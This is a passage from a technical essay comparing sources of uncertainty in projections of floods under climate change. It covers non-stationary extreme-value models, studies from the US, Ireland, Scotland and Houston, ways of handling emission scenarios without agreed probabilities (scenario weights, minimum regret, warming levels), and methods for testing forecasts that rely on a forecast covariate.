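Van Dusen, Rajagopalan and colleagues (2020), in *21st Century Flood Risk Projections at Select Sites*, used the same approach at 12 river gauges in or near US national parks, including Yosemite and Mount Rainier, with basins of about 130 to 30,000 square kilometres. They fitted the GEV to the largest daily flow of each flood season from 1951 to 2005. The candidate covariates were the season's average rainfall, its average flow as simulated by a hydrological model, and the same two quantities for the previous season, to allow for snow already on the ground. A non-stationary model performed better than the stationary one at all 12 sites, and the best model included the simulated flow at eight of them.

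Simulated flow can work as a covariate even when the hydrological model is badly biased, because the regression only needs the simulated seasonal averages to rise and fall with the observed flows. They did so at several sites where the bias was large. The simulation also accounts for snowmelt and drying soil, which rainfall alone misses. This partly answers the objection that rainfall is only one cause of floods, but a projection then depends on a hydrological model as well as a climate model.

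The study used 64 projections of future climate, from 32 climate models under two emission pathways. Each simulation picked a climate model at random, took a block of years from it (20 years from 2040–2069, for example), and used the fitted GEV to calculate the chance of exceeding a critical flow within the block. Repeating this many times gave a distribution of risks. Flood risk fell in the Southwest and rose in the north and east. Every simulation for a site used the same best-fitting GEV, so the width of the distribution reflects differences between climate models and between blocks of years, but not uncertainty in the GEV's parameters, even where the record is short or noisy.

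A much larger analysis, published in 2024, covers 3,885 stream gauges across the contiguous United States. It used gamma regressions instead of the GEV to relate each season's largest daily flow to that season's average rainfall and temperature over the basin. It combined the four seasons by simulation to get the yearly maximum, then applied projections from 28 climate models under four emission scenarios. The projected 2-year flood for 2071–2100 was larger than in 1985–2014 at 73% to 74% of gauges, depending on the scenario. The 500-year flood was larger at 77% to 82% of gauges.

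They did test these shifts for statistical significance, but only against the error in the average of the 28 models. They treated the models as independent and calculated that error as the spread between models divided by the square root of 28. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.3, as in the example from the third section, the true error of the average is at least three times as large. Many of the shifts would probably still be significant, but the test doesn't account for error in the fitted regressions, whose coefficients stayed fixed. It also can't show whether the link between seasonal weather and floods will hold, which the researchers list as their main limitation.

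None of these three American analyses supports the claim that projection spread outweighs parameter uncertainty. The two later ones varied only the projections, so their results would be the same however large the parameter error was.

### Sea level as a direct covariate

Thejll and colleagues used mean sea level as the covariate at Esbjerg. It affects coastal floods almost directly, because a rise of 10 cm lifts a storm tide of a given strength by about 10 cm. They gave a single combined estimate for 2100 and did not separate the contribution of each source of uncertainty.

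Figures from other coasts give a rough idea of how much each uncertainty contributes. In Hunter's first projection, the standard deviation of the sea-level rise by 2100 was 0.168 m. At Norfolk, Wong's 5–95% range for the 100-year surge was 0.93 m wide, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.28 m. If both figures applied to one port, the sea-level forecast would account for about a quarter of the variance of the 100-year level. For the 2-year surge, where Wong's range was 0.11 m wide, the sea-level forecast's share would be about 96%.

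Hunter's second projection, a rise of 1.0 m, has a standard deviation of about 0.36 m. That raises the sea-level share of the uncertainty in the 100-year flood to about 60%. So the covariate forecast can dominate on a coast even for rare floods, if the projected rise is uncertain enough. A port with a shorter record than Norfolk's 86 years would have a larger tail error, which would lower the sea-level share.

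### Studies that simulate the floods

Meresa and colleagues made the most systematic comparison, on the Boyne, Blackwater, Slaney and Newport rivers in Ireland. They combined 12 CMIP6 climate models, five bias-correction methods, 300 parameter sets for a rainfall–runoff model and three distributions for the yearly maxima (GEV, log-normal and log-logistic). This gave 54,000 estimates of each flood, all under one emission pathway. They then used analysis of variance to divide the variation among these estimates into a share for each choice and a share for interactions, where the effect of one choice depends on another.

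For the change in the 100-year flood between 1976–2005 and 2070–2099, the ranking depended on the river:

- On the Blackwater, the climate models contributed most, at 36.5%. They also led on the Slaney.
- On the Newport, the smallest of the four basins, the choice of distribution led with 36.3%.
- On the Boyne, where engineers have deepened the channel and drained the fields, bias correction led with 30%. The distribution contributed 25.5% and the climate models 22.5%.

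Interactions accounted for 16% to 25%, and the rainfall–runoff parameters usually for about 5%. The Boyne's published shares add up to more than 100% once the rainfall–runoff parameters are included, so they are probably approximate.

Meresa and colleagues also varied one choice at a time while holding the others fixed, and the largest source of uncertainty changed for two rivers. Climate models now contributed the most on the Newport and the choice of distribution contributed the most on the Slaney, the reverse of the result from the analysis of variance. This may be partly because the one-at-a-time comparison fitted distributions to floods from all of 1976–2100, while the analysis of variance used the change between two 30-year periods.

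Each choice's share also depends on how many options the study tried for it. If the options were random draws from a larger set, the variance among 12 climate models would on average be 11/12 of the variance in the full set, but the variance among three distributions would be only 2/3 of it. Adjusting for this on the Boyne raises the distribution's share from 25.5 to about 38 and bias correction's from 30 to about 37.5, on the same scale, and leaves the climate models' at about 25. The order of the top two therefore depends on how many methods the team tried.

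More seriously, the team varied the type of distribution but did not account for the error in fitting it. Thirty yearly maxima give only a rough estimate of a 100-year flood. In the engineer's example, a 50-year record gave a standard error of 47 on a 100-year flood of 275. With 30 years it would be about 61, or 22%. The ratio between the 100-year floods estimated from two independent 30-year periods would then have a standard error of roughly 30%, even if the climate had not changed.

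Each climate model simulates its own random weather, so 12 models that agreed exactly about the climate would still give 12 quite different changes in the 100-year flood. The analysis of variance would attribute most of that scatter to the climate models. The 36.5% it attributes to them on the Blackwater is therefore partly sampling error, and the study design cannot show how much.

Beevers, Collet and colleagues (2020), in *The influence of climate model uncertainty on fluvial flood hazard estimation*, did include fitting error. They studied a 5 km stretch of the River Don near Aberdeen and measured the flooded area by running 10,000 simulations of a hydraulic model for each test and period. In one test, they varied the climate input, using river flows derived from 11 versions of a single climate model. In another, they varied the extreme-value estimate across its 95% confidence interval,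 using both the GEV and the generalised Pareto distribution. In a third, they varied the roughness of the channel and floodplain.

The extreme-value estimate contributed slightly more to the uncertainty in flooded area than the climate input did, and roughness contributed least, for both the 10-year and the 100-year flood. The range of flooded area from the climate input grew by 38% between 1961–1990 and the end of the century, while the range from the extreme-value estimate grew by 24%. The climate input came from 11 variants of one model under one emission scenario, which span less than a set of independently built models, and Beevers and colleagues say that a broader ensemble might give different results. The relationship between peak flow and flooded area also bends near 230 and 270 cubic metres per second, probably because of the terrain, so equal errors in flow do not cause equal errors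 in area.

Hydrologists studied extreme rainfall over White Oak Bayou, a heavily built-up basin of 310 square kilometres in Houston, Texas. They calculated changes in rainfall statistics from five climate models and drew 51 possible future climates from a weighted combination of them. For each climate, they used a weather generator to produce 50 rainfall records, each 30 years long, and fitted a stationary GEV distribution to every record. The scatter between the 50 records from one climate was 1.5 to 2.5 times the scatter between climates for most events in 2021–2050, and two to three times as large in 2071–2100.

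The team describes the first kind of scatter as stochastic uncertainty, from natural variability. But all 50 records share the same climate and procedure, so the estimates differ only because 30 years of rain are too few to estimate the tail precisely. A parametric bootstrap measures parameter uncertainty in the same way. For 2021–2050, the total range of the future estimates, including differences between climate models, was about as wide as the range around the estimate from the historical record, which comes from the fitting alone.

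The climate share of the uncertainty would be larger if it were calculated from the raw spread between models. The models' factors for the change in monthly rainfall ranged from 0.3 to 2.2, but the weighted combination had a much narrower range because the weighting method gives more weight to models that agree with each other.

The Houston study also shows a kind of error that neither share includes. The team had fitted a GEV distribution to the historical record, with a location parameter that rises with global temperature. For 2020 it gave a 100-year hourly rainfall of 127 mm at one gauge, against 112 mm from a stationary fit. Using projected global temperatures would have raised the estimate further. But the weather generator, which was driven by regional rainfall from climate models, gave a median estimate for 2021–2050 below the historical one under all three emission scenarios, so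 the two methods give opposite directions of change.

### The studies side by side

| Site | Method | Largest contributor | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truckee River | Projected rainfall and temperature in a fitted GEV | Climate models and starting conditions outweigh pathways; parameter error not separated | 50 years of simulated floods; 234 projections |
| 12 US national park gauges | Projected rainfall and simulated seasonal flow in a fitted GEV | Not ranked | Coefficients fixed |
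| 3,885 US gauges | Projected rainfall and temperature in fitted gamma regressions | Not ranked | Coefficients fixed; only the error of the ensemble average tested |
| Esbjerg | Projected mean sea level in a fitted GEV | Not ranked | Sea level acts almost one for one |
| Four Irish rivers | Rainfall–runoff model, then a new distribution | Climate models on two rivers, distribution on one, bias correction on one | 30-year periods; one pathway; fitting error not varied |
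| River Don | Simulated flows, new distributions and a hydraulic model | Extreme-value estimate, by a small margin | One climate model; one scenario |
| White Oak Bayou, Houston | Weather generator, then a new GEV | Random variation between 30-year records | Five climate models, weighted towards agreement |

Only the last three rows compare climate-model spread with some part of the uncertainty in the tail estimate, and all three come from simulated weather or floods. The studies closest to the engineer's method do not compare the two errors. Two of the Irish rivers support the claim that projection spread dominates, although part of the spread there is sampling error, and the results for the Don and Houston count against it.

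### Lead time, rarity, record length and the link

The invented river from the previous section can show what the balance between the uncertainties depends on. It has a 50-year record, a covariate error of 0.8 and a link coefficient of 10 that acts only on the location. The table gives the covariate forecast's share of the total variance for increasingly rare floods. The first row uses the values above, the next three rows each change one condition, and the last row changes all three. The covariate error of 1.6 represents a forecast for a later date. With a link coefficient of 30, rainfall would explain about 30% of the past variance of yearly floods.

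| Case | 2-year flood | 10-year flood | 100-year flood | 1,000-year flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original river | 32% | 19% | 3% | under 1% |
| Record of 100 years | 48% | 32% | 5% | 1% |
| Covariate error of 1.6 | 60% | 46% | 10% | 2% |
| Link coefficient of 30 | 81% | 68% | 20% | 4% |
| All three changes | 96% | 94% | 66% | 24% |

No single change makes the covariate the largest source of uncertainty for the 100-year flood. For the 2-year flood, either a longer lead time or a stronger link between the covariate and flood size is enough. If the covariate acted through the scale parameter, it would stretch the whole tail and account for a larger share of the uncertainty in rare floods, but the error from the shape parameter grows even faster as floods become rarer.

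The published results only partly fit this picture. Rarity has the largest effect of the four conditions in the table, but Meresa and colleagues found broadly similar shares for the 10-, 50- and 100-year floods in Ireland, and Beevers and colleagues found the same ranking for the 10- and 100-year floods on the Don. The Irish shares probably stay similar because the climate models' share includes the sampling error in rare floods, and so does not shrink as the flood becomes rarer. The Don result is harder to explain, and Beevers and colleagues found it interesting because they had expected the extreme-value error to grow with the return period.

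The results for lead time are also mixed. On the Don, the range from the climate input grew faster than the range from the extreme-value estimate. In Houston, the random share increased towards the end of the century, perhaps because the weighting kept the climate share small. No team repeated its comparison using records of different lengths, so the evidence on record length comes from the algebra and from single-site refits such as those at Norfolk and Delfzijl.

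An engineer can also use the shares to see where better information would help most. On the original river, a perfect forecast of average rainfall would reduce the standard error of the 100-year flood from 49 to 48, while ten more years of river measurements would reduce it to about 45. For the 2-year flood, the perfect forecast would help more, reducing the standard error from about 14 to 11, compared with about 13 for ten more years of measurements.

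## When scenarios have no agreed probabilities

The flood estimates so far assume a single path of emissions. That may matter little to an engineer who works with regional rainfall, but in the CMIP6 projections the choice of path accounts for more than half of the uncertainty in global temperature by the end of the century. Averaging over the paths requires a probability for each one. Scenarios normally have no probabilities because emissions depend on human decisions, much as future AI capability depends on whether developers pause.

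### The dispute over emission scenarios

In 2000 the IPCC published 40 emission scenarios for the 21st century. The scenario team held that nobody could assign a likelihood to any of them and that the full range best described the uncertainty. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001) that a response to global warming has to start from how likely it is. Two members of the scenario team, Grubler and Nakicenovic, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001) that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not guess which was most likely.

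The best reason for experts to assign probabilities to scenarios is that decision-makers will inevitably make their own estimates if experts decline, without the established techniques for controlling bias. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) gives this as Schneider's side of the argument. A town that builds a levee for a middling scenario, for example, has acted as if the worst one were unlikely, even if nobody wrote down a number.

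The best reason against assigning probabilities to scenarios is that experts may have no reliable ones to give. Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004), in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, use the term "deep uncertainty" for situations where decision-makers don't know, or can't agree on, the right model, the probabilities of its inputs, or how to value the outcomes. They accept probability distributions for physical quantities such as climate sensitivity, which researchers can estimate from past temperatures. The past is a weaker guide to the social and economic forces behind emissions, because these change over time and depend on one another, and the 21st century may differ from the 20th as much as the 20th did from the 19th. Lempert and colleagues also doubt that probabilities from experts would resolve disagreements, since people tend to give the most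 credence to the distribution that fits their own values. Emissions forecasts, unlike rainfall forecasts, can also change the outcome they predict, because a forecast of high emissions may prompt a policy that lowers them.

These two reasons are compatible. Planners may need weights that experts cannot reliably provide.

The argument later narrowed to the highest pathway, RCP8.5 in CMIP5 and its CMIP6 successor, which many studies treated as the world without climate policy. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters called this misleading, because the pathway needed roughly a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues answered that RCP8.5 had matched total emissions since 2005 to within about 1%. That match is weak evidence about 2100, since the pathways had hardly separated by 2020. A better reason to keep simulating that much warming is that forests and soils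 might absorb less carbon than expected, so lower emissions could still produce high concentrations.

The IPCC's sixth assessment gave no scenario a probability, but described the likelihood of the highest emissions as low, given recent changes in energy. The designers of the CMIP7 scenarios judged emissions at that level implausible and chose a lower top pathway. Researchers now agree fairly widely that the highest emissions are unlikely, but they have not agreed on probabilities for the other scenarios. Some are still trying to estimate them. *Estimating the likelihood of GHG concentration scenarios from probabilistic IAM simulations* proposes doing so by comparing each scenario's emissions with those from many runs of integrated assessment models, which simulate the economy, energy use and emissions together. The resulting likelihoods can be no better than those models' assumptions about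 technology and politics.

### One flood under three scenarios

Suppose the engineer uses global temperature as her covariate instead of rainfall. Over her record, it averaged 1 °C above pre-industrial levels. To keep the numbers simple, the link coefficients stay at 20 for the location and 0.1 for the log of the scale, now per degree of warming above that average. Under three scenarios, warming reaches 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 °C above pre-industrial levels by the 2070s. Within each scenario, climate models' projections have a standard deviation of 0.5 °C.

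| Scenario | Warming in the 2070s | 100-year flood | Flood if warming is 0.5 °C lower or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.5 °C | 294 | 275 to 314 |
| Middle | 2.5 °C | 334 | 314 to 354 |
| High | 3.5 °C | 375 | 354 to 397 |

The simplest option is to report this table as it stands, which avoids inventing probabilities. Each row is a proper estimate that depends on a stated assumption. If all the rows support the same choice of levee, there is no need to agree on weights. That would nearly be the case on the Truckee, where projections varied more within a pathway than between pathways.

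When the rows of the table disagree, the reader has to decide how much weight to give each scenario. *Characterizing the deep uncertainties surrounding coastal flood hazard projections* (2018) notes that decision-makers already face a confusing array of projections, some of them scenarios with no formal probabilities. A town council is unlikely to know more about future emissions than the people who made the table. It may pick the middle row because it is in the middle, but that choice also weights the scenarios.

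### Weighting the scenarios

The engineer can instead choose several sets of weights and show the result for each. As with any integrated estimate, she averages the chances of exceeding a given flow, not the three floods.

| Weights (low, middle, high) | 100-year flood | Share of the chance from the high scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 320 | 25% |
| 20%, 70%, 10% | 333 | 20% |
| Equal | 342 | 58% |
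| 10%, 30%, 60% | 359 | 78% |

With equal weights on the three scenarios, the combined estimate is 342, while the plain average of the three floods is 334. The high scenario has a third of the weight but contributes more than half of the chance of a flood exceeding 342. Its weight therefore matters most, and it is also the scenario whose plausibility people dispute.

These four quite different opinions about emissions give flood estimates only 39 cubic metres per second apart. That is less than the standard error from fitting 50 floods, which was 47 even before any extrapolation. A long argument about the weights would therefore be less useful on this river than it seems.

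Weights used like this can summarise many cases without being claims about the world, a distinction that Lempert and colleagues make. For example, people who disagree about how much weight to put on high warming can still use the finding that policy A is better for anyone who gives it more than half the weight.

*A Subjective Bayesian Framework for Synthesizing Deep Uncertainties in Climate Risk Management* analyzes a hypothetical house in Norfolk, Virginia, whose owner must decide whether to raise it. The study combined four models of sea-level rise with four emission pathways, then reweighted the simulations to match three beliefs about the rise by 2100. Raising the house by about six feet would cost 73% of its value. The expected savings in flood damage were about half the house's value under a belief in slow rise, roughly equal to the cost under an intermediate belief, and more than the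 house's whole value under a belief in rapid rise.

Two other results are useful even to an owner with no opinion about sea level. Raising the house by only a few feet was a poor choice under all three beliefs, because the fixed cost is high. The calculation can also be run in reverse to show which simulations a belief relies on. The belief in a rapid rise relied mostly on a single ice-sheet model, particularly its runs under RCP8.5, so someone who thinks that pathway implausible has a reason to doubt the belief.

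### Stating the flood for a level of warming

Another option is to state the flood for a given rise in global temperature instead of a given year, and to treat when the world will reach that rise as a separate question. In the table, warming increases steadily from 1.5 °C in 2030 under the middle and high scenarios, and stays at 1.5 °C under the low one.

| Warming level | 100-year flood | Low scenario | Middle scenario | High scenario |
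|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 °C | 294 | 2030 | 2030 | 2030 |
| 2 °C | 314 | Not reached | About 2052 | About 2041 |
| 3 °C | 354 | Not reached | About 2097 | About 2064 |

The column of floods doesn't depend on an emission scenario, so it avoids uncertainty about emissions. It also avoids much of the disagreement between climate models, because models that warm too much can still be realistic about the change per degree. The models' 0.5 °C disagreement, which moved the flood by about 20 either way in the earlier table, now affects only the dates.

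The local response, meaning how much the river changes per degree of warming, is still uncertain, and the tail model still has its own error. If climate models put the increase in the 100-year flood anywhere from 30 to 50 cubic metres per second per degree, the size of that flood is uncertain by 10 cubic metres per second either way at 2 °C and by 20 at 3 °C.

The method also assumes that the route to a given temperature does not matter. A world passing through 2 °C on its way to 4 °C differs from one that has settled at 2 °C, where the oceans have had time to catch up with the land. Sulphate pollution in the air, which affects rainfall, can also differ between routes. The assumption works worst for coasts, because sea level goes on rising for centuries after the temperature stops, so global temperature alone does not give a coastal engineer the sea level she needs as her covariate.

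The warming-level method suits decisions that can wait for a signal, such as a plan to raise a levee when the world reaches 2 °C. If engineers must size the levee once, they still face the scenario question, because the chance of overtopping during the levee's life depends on when each warming level arrives, and the dates in the table vary by scenario.

### UK droughts at 1.5, 2 and 3 °C

British regulators expect water companies to withstand a once-in-500-years drought. Jha, Barker and colleagues, in *Evolution of nonstationary hydrological drought characteristics in the UK under warming*, estimated how such droughts change at three levels of warming in 200 river catchments. They used river flows that four hydrological models had simulated from 12 climate projections. They counted a drought when the flow stayed, for at least 30 days, below the level that the river exceeded on 90% of days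 at that time of year in 1989–2018. For each drought they recorded the duration, the severity (the total shortfall of water) and the intensity (severity divided by duration).

They then found the 30-year periods in which warming passed each level, pooled the droughts from all 12 projections, and fitted a GEV distribution with a temperature-dependent location parameter and constant scale and shape.

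Drought severity rose at most catchments, and rose more at higher warming, for both common and rare droughts. For rare droughts, the largest increases came in spring. Changes in duration were less uniform. Ten-year summer droughts became shorter but more severe and more intense, while 500-year droughts in autumn and winter became longer, which matters because reservoirs and groundwater refill in winter. The four hydrological models broadly agreed, and the results depended more on the drought's rarity and season than on the choice of model.

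Temperature significantly improved the fit for drought duration in almost all catchments at 3 °C, but for intensity it did so in few catchments at the lower warming levels. The number of catchments where it helped fell between 1.5 and 2 °C, then rose again at 3 °C. Jha and colleagues suspect this is because the temperature data were built on the assumption that local climate changes in proportion to global temperature. Another possible reason is that they matched each drought to the daily temperature at the time. Hot weather often accompanies dry weather, so some of the link may reflect the weather during a drought rather than the effect of long-term warming.

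The results let a water company plan for a 2 °C world without deciding which decade it will arrive in. But the study does not test whether a different climate model or a slower route to 2 °C would give different droughts, because all 12 projections come from variants of one model under one pathway, RCP8.5.

Jha and colleagues' warming levels refer to UK temperature relative to 1989–2018, so their 2 °C is a hotter world than the Paris Agreement's 2 °C, which is measured from pre-industrial times. Where the 3 °C period would have run past 2100, they used 2070–2100 instead, which probably understates the change at 3 °C. They describe the river-flow data as ending in 2080, and it is unclear how they filled the later years.

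### Choosing a levee without a single distribution

Some decision rules, such as minimum regret, need no scenario weights. Regret is the difference between what a choice costs in a given scenario and what the best choice for that scenario would have cost. The rule picks the option whose largest regret across scenarios is smallest.

Suppose the town can choose among three levees, each built to hold back the 100-year flood of one scenario. They cost 10, 20 and 32 million dollars, and every overtopping causes 30 million dollars of damage. For simplicity, the example assumes 2070s warming throughout the levee's 50-year life. The table gives regrets in millions of dollars, with flood damage taken as its expected value within each scenario.

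| Levee holds back | Regret, low scenario | Regret, middle scenario | Regret, high scenario | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 294 | 0 | 6 | 24 | 24 |
| 334 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 375 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 10 |

The minimum-regret choice is the levee for 334. A town that minimised its cost in the worst scenario would instead choose the levee for 375, which costs 47 million in the high scenario, compared with 50 million for the levee for 334. By minimising regret, the town avoids spending 12 million more on construction to save 3 million in one scenario.

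Engineers more often look for a robust design, meaning one that performs acceptably in every case they consider. Sharma, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *A safety factor approach to designing urban infrastructure for dynamic conditions*, did this for a stormwater pipe in Ellicott City, Maryland; Boulder, Colorado; and Los Angeles. They combined nine sets of climate-model rainfall, four assumptions about how much rain runs off the ground, and three lifetimes for the pipe to make 108 cases. For each case they calculated the pipe's reliability, the probability that it never floods during its lifetime. They multiplied the diameter from the standard design guidance by a safety factor and looked for a factor large enough in all 108 cases.

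Multiplying pipe diameters by 1.4 to 1.7, depending on the place, roughly achieved the reliability intended for a 100-year standard. A 500-year standard needed factors of 2.0 to 2.3. The capacity of a full pipe grows with the diameter to the power 8/3, so a pipe 1.4 times as wide carries about 2.5 times as much water, and one 1.7 times as wide carries about four times as much. Sharma and colleagues describe the extra cost as sizable.

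They also found that differences in projected rainfall affected reliability more than runoff or lifetime did. The finding is plausible, but the method favours it. They added the sources of uncertainty in sequence and credited each with its interactions with those added after it. Climate came first, so it was credited with all of its interactions with runoff and lifetime. It also had nine options, compared with four for runoff and three for lifetime.

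The 108 cases do not compare emission pathways. Sharma and colleagues used one climate model's projections under RCP8.5 for the covariates in their statistical rainfall models, such as the temperature of the tropical Atlantic. They caution that this ignores natural variability and errors in that model. A pipe that passes all 108 cases could still fail under conditions they leave out.

### When the worst case decides

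If a design must pass every scenario, the most demanding scenario determines the design. Adding a tenth set of rainfall projections could raise the pipe's safety factor or leave it unchanged, but never lower it, however unlikely the new projections were. The analyst who chooses the scenarios therefore has a great deal of influence over the result, and the rule doesn't require her to consider how likely each one is.

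Minimum regret has the same weakness. If the levee example included a fourth scenario, with 4.5 °C of warming in the 2070s, the levee for 334 would cost 77 million in that scenario and the one for 375 would cost 61 million. The largest regret of the smaller levee would rise from 3 million to 16 million, while that of the bigger one would stay at 10 million, so the bigger levee would become the minimum-regret choice. The town would then spend another 12 million on construction without any new evidence about emissions.

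Lempert and colleagues concede that the choice of models and input ranges is subjective, and say that their approach is in many respects more subjective than one based on expert probabilities. They defend it by arguing that it makes people state openly which futures they are leaving themselves exposed to. They suggest that reviewers ask which plausible cases the analyst left out. The levee example suggests that reviewers should also check whether the analysis includes implausible cases.

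A probability can help here even when nobody agrees on its value. Lempert and colleagues describe calculating how likely a bad future must be before a planner should abandon a robust strategy. With the original three scenarios, the bigger levee has the lower expected cost only if the high scenario has a probability of at least 58%. With the fourth scenario added and the remaining probability on the middle one, the bigger levee has the lower expected cost if the 4.5 °C future has a probability above about 21%. Experts who disagree about whether that probability is 1% or 5% can still agree that it is below 21%. The smaller levee then has the lower expected cost, although the bigger one was the minimum-regret choice.

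## Testing a forecast that has two sources of error

Suppose the town has built its levee, and by 2080 the floods have been larger than the engineer forecast. The rainfall forecast may have been too low, the flood model may have underestimated the flooding that a given amount of rain causes, or both. A better rainfall forecast would not fix a bad flood model, so the town needs to know whether one or both failed.

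### Ex post and ex ante forecasts

An ex ante forecast uses only what the forecaster knew in advance, so she puts the predicted rainfall into the flood model. For an ex post forecast, she waits until the rain has fallen and puts the actual rainfall into the same model. The textbook section *Forecasting with regression* allows her to use the later values of the covariate, but not to refit the model to the floods she is testing it on.

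If $z_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed flood level, $\hat x$ the predicted covariate and $x$ the actual one, then

$$z_{\text{obs}}-z(\hat x)=\left[z_{\text{obs}}-z(x)\right]+\left[z(x)-z(\hat x)\right].$$

The left side is the ex ante error. The first bracket is the ex post error, which comes from the tail model and from chance. The second bracket is the covariate forecast error after it has passed through the model.

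The engineer expected average rainfall to be 0.7 standard deviations above its past value. Suppose it turned out to be 1.5 above. Ignoring the variation between wet and dry years, her model puts the flood exceeded in half of all years at 126 cubic metres per second with the forecast rainfall (ex ante) and 143 with the actual rainfall (ex post). If the median of 30 observed yearly floods is 150, her forecast was 24 too low. The error in the rainfall forecast accounts for 17 of that. The remaining 7 could easily be chance, because the median of 30 yearly floods has a standard error of about 10.

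She should compare both figures with a stationary forecast, which here would have been 111. If the ex post forecast beats the stationary one and the ex ante forecast does not, the link between rainfall and floods is sound, but nobody can forecast the rainfall well enough to use it.

The ex post error still has several sources. In *The Decomposition of Forecasting Error*, Haitovsky, Treyz and Su (1974) used ex post and ex ante runs to trace the errors of two economic models. They warn that other methods are needed to measure the error from estimating coefficients on a short sample. They also show that the parts of the error add up exactly only in linear models. Their own models were close enough to linear for this not to matter, but a model of event frequency may not be.

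Suppose an analyst predicts $e^{x}$ events a year and forecasts $x$ at 2.5, which gives 12 events. But $x$ reaches 3.3 and the true rate is $e^{1.5x}$, so 141 events occur. Correcting $x$ alone would add 15 events to the forecast, and correcting the coefficient alone would add 30. The other 84 missed events arise because both were wrong, and the ex post comparison attributes all 84 to the tail model. If the analyst compares logarithms of the counts instead, this overlap falls from about two-thirds of the error to about a sixth.

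### Feldstein's result

Economists met this problem early, because a forecast of household spending, for example, needs a forecast of income. The usual formula for the error of a regression forecast treats the future covariate as a known number. Feldstein (1971), in *The Error of Forecast in Econometric Models when the Forecast-Period Exogenous Variables are Stochastic*, derived the standard error for the case where it is random. With one covariate, measured from its past average, and independent errors, the variance of the forecast error is

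$$\sigma_e^2+\operatorname{Var}(\hat a)+\hat x^2\operatorname{Var}(\hat b)+b^2s^2+s^2\operatorname{Var}(\hat b).$$

Here $\sigma_e$ is the scatter of single outcomes, $\hat a$ and $\hat b$ are the fitted constant and link coefficient, $b$ is the true coefficient, and $s$ is the standard error of the covariate forecast $\hat x$. The usual formula includes only the first three terms.

In the worked flood example, where the covariate forecast was 2.5 ± 0.8, the standard error of the location is 11.2 using the usual formula without the yearly scatter and 14.1 using the full formula. Leaving out the scatter would make the reported range for the location about a fifth too narrow, but it would make little difference to the 100-year flood.

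Tashman, Bakken and Buzas (2000) reported that most business-forecasting software supplied only prediction intervals that left out the error in forecasting the explanatory variable. Tashman (2018) was still warning about such intervals in *Beware of Standard Prediction Intervals for Causal Models*.

Feldstein also discussed how hard it is to define a forecast interval. The forecast contains the product $\hat b\hat x$, and the product of two normal variables is not normal. Its compounding term is positive when both errors are high or both are low, which stretches the upper tail and shortens the lower one. In the worked flood example, the product has a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 13.2. A normal curve would put its 5–95% range at 3 to 47, but the correct range is about 6 to 49. The difference is small here, but it grows as the errors become large relative to the means of $\hat b$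 and $\hat x$.

*Consistent forecast intervals when the forecast-period exogenous variables are stochastic* (1996) makes the same point about the most favourable case, in which the covariate forecasts are normal, and proposes a bootstrap. In simulations, the bootstrap intervals contained the outcome about as often as they should. Greene also suggests bootstrapping when discussing the variance of the product in *Econometrics I*, a set of lecture slides.

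The errors in the coefficient and the covariate may be correlated when both estimates come from the same few years. If the errors are jointly normal with covariance $C$, the variance formula in Bohrnstedt and Goldberger (1969) has the extra terms $2bxC+C^2$. A correlation of 0.5 would raise the 13.2 to 16.0, and a correlation of −0.5 would lower it to 9.8.

### Old climate projections as a test

A climate model needs a forecast of emissions, much as a flood model needs a forecast of rainfall. Even a model with perfect physics would have projected the wrong warming if its users had assumed, as some did, that carbon dioxide would reach 450 parts per million in 2020 (RealClimate, 2019).

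*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) tested 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 against the temperatures that followed. It first compared projected and observed trends over time, which is an ex ante test. It then compared projected and observed warming per unit of forcing. Forcing is the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences. A projection counted as consistent if the 95% confidence interval for its difference from observations included zero.

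Ten of the 17 projections (59%) were consistent on temperature alone, and 14 (82%) were consistent after the correction for forcing. The correction made five projections consistent and one inconsistent.

| | Consistent after correction | Inconsistent after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent on temperature alone | 9 | 1 |
| Inconsistent on temperature alone | 5 | 2 |

One of the five was Scenario B from James Hansen's 1988 paper, the best-known projection of the set. It overestimated warming by about 54%, and its forcing rose 27% faster than the observed forcing. It therefore projected roughly 20% too much warming per unit of forcing (1.54/1.27), which was within the test's margin of error. Emissions and other inputs explain much of the overestimate, but the model may also have been somewhat too sensitive.

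The projection that moved out was J. Murray Mitchell's, from 1970. It had the second-highest skill score of the 17 on temperature alone. Mitchell's model ignored the time the oceans take to absorb heat and assumed that the atmosphere adjusts instantly to a change in forcing, so it warmed too much for a given forcing. He also left out every influence except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too small, and the two errors roughly cancelled. An analyst who used only the ex ante test would have ranked this model near the top.

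The second test only approximates an ex post forecast. Hausfather and colleagues assumed that warming is proportional to forcing rather than rerunning the old models with the actual forcing. This assumption works badly when the projected forcing follows a very different path from the real one. Hansen's Scenario C, in which forcing stays roughly constant after 2000, failed the corrected test, though Scenarios A and B passed it with the same model.

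The margin of error also includes uncertainty about the actual forcing, so some of the rise from 10 to 14 may have happened because the test became easier to pass. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than assuming no warming, the projections averaged 0.69 on both tests. But the correction improved the scores of the projections with the worst inputs. Scenario B's score, for example, rose from 0.48 to 0.79.

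### Why extremes resist such tests

Scientists measure global temperature every year, and a few decades of measurements are enough to see a trend. In that time, a given site usually has no 100-year flood to compare with the forecast.

Suppose the engineer estimates a 1% chance each year that the river exceeds a certain flow, but the true chance is 2%. The river would still have a 36% chance of going 50 years without exceeding that flow. A reviewer who wants at most a 5% risk of wrongly rejecting the 1% estimate would need to see at least three exceedances in the 50 years. At the true rate of 2%, that happens only about 8% of the time.

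To catch the error four times in five, with the same 5% risk of a false alarm, the reviewer needs approximately

$$n\approx\left[\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right]^2\approx790$$

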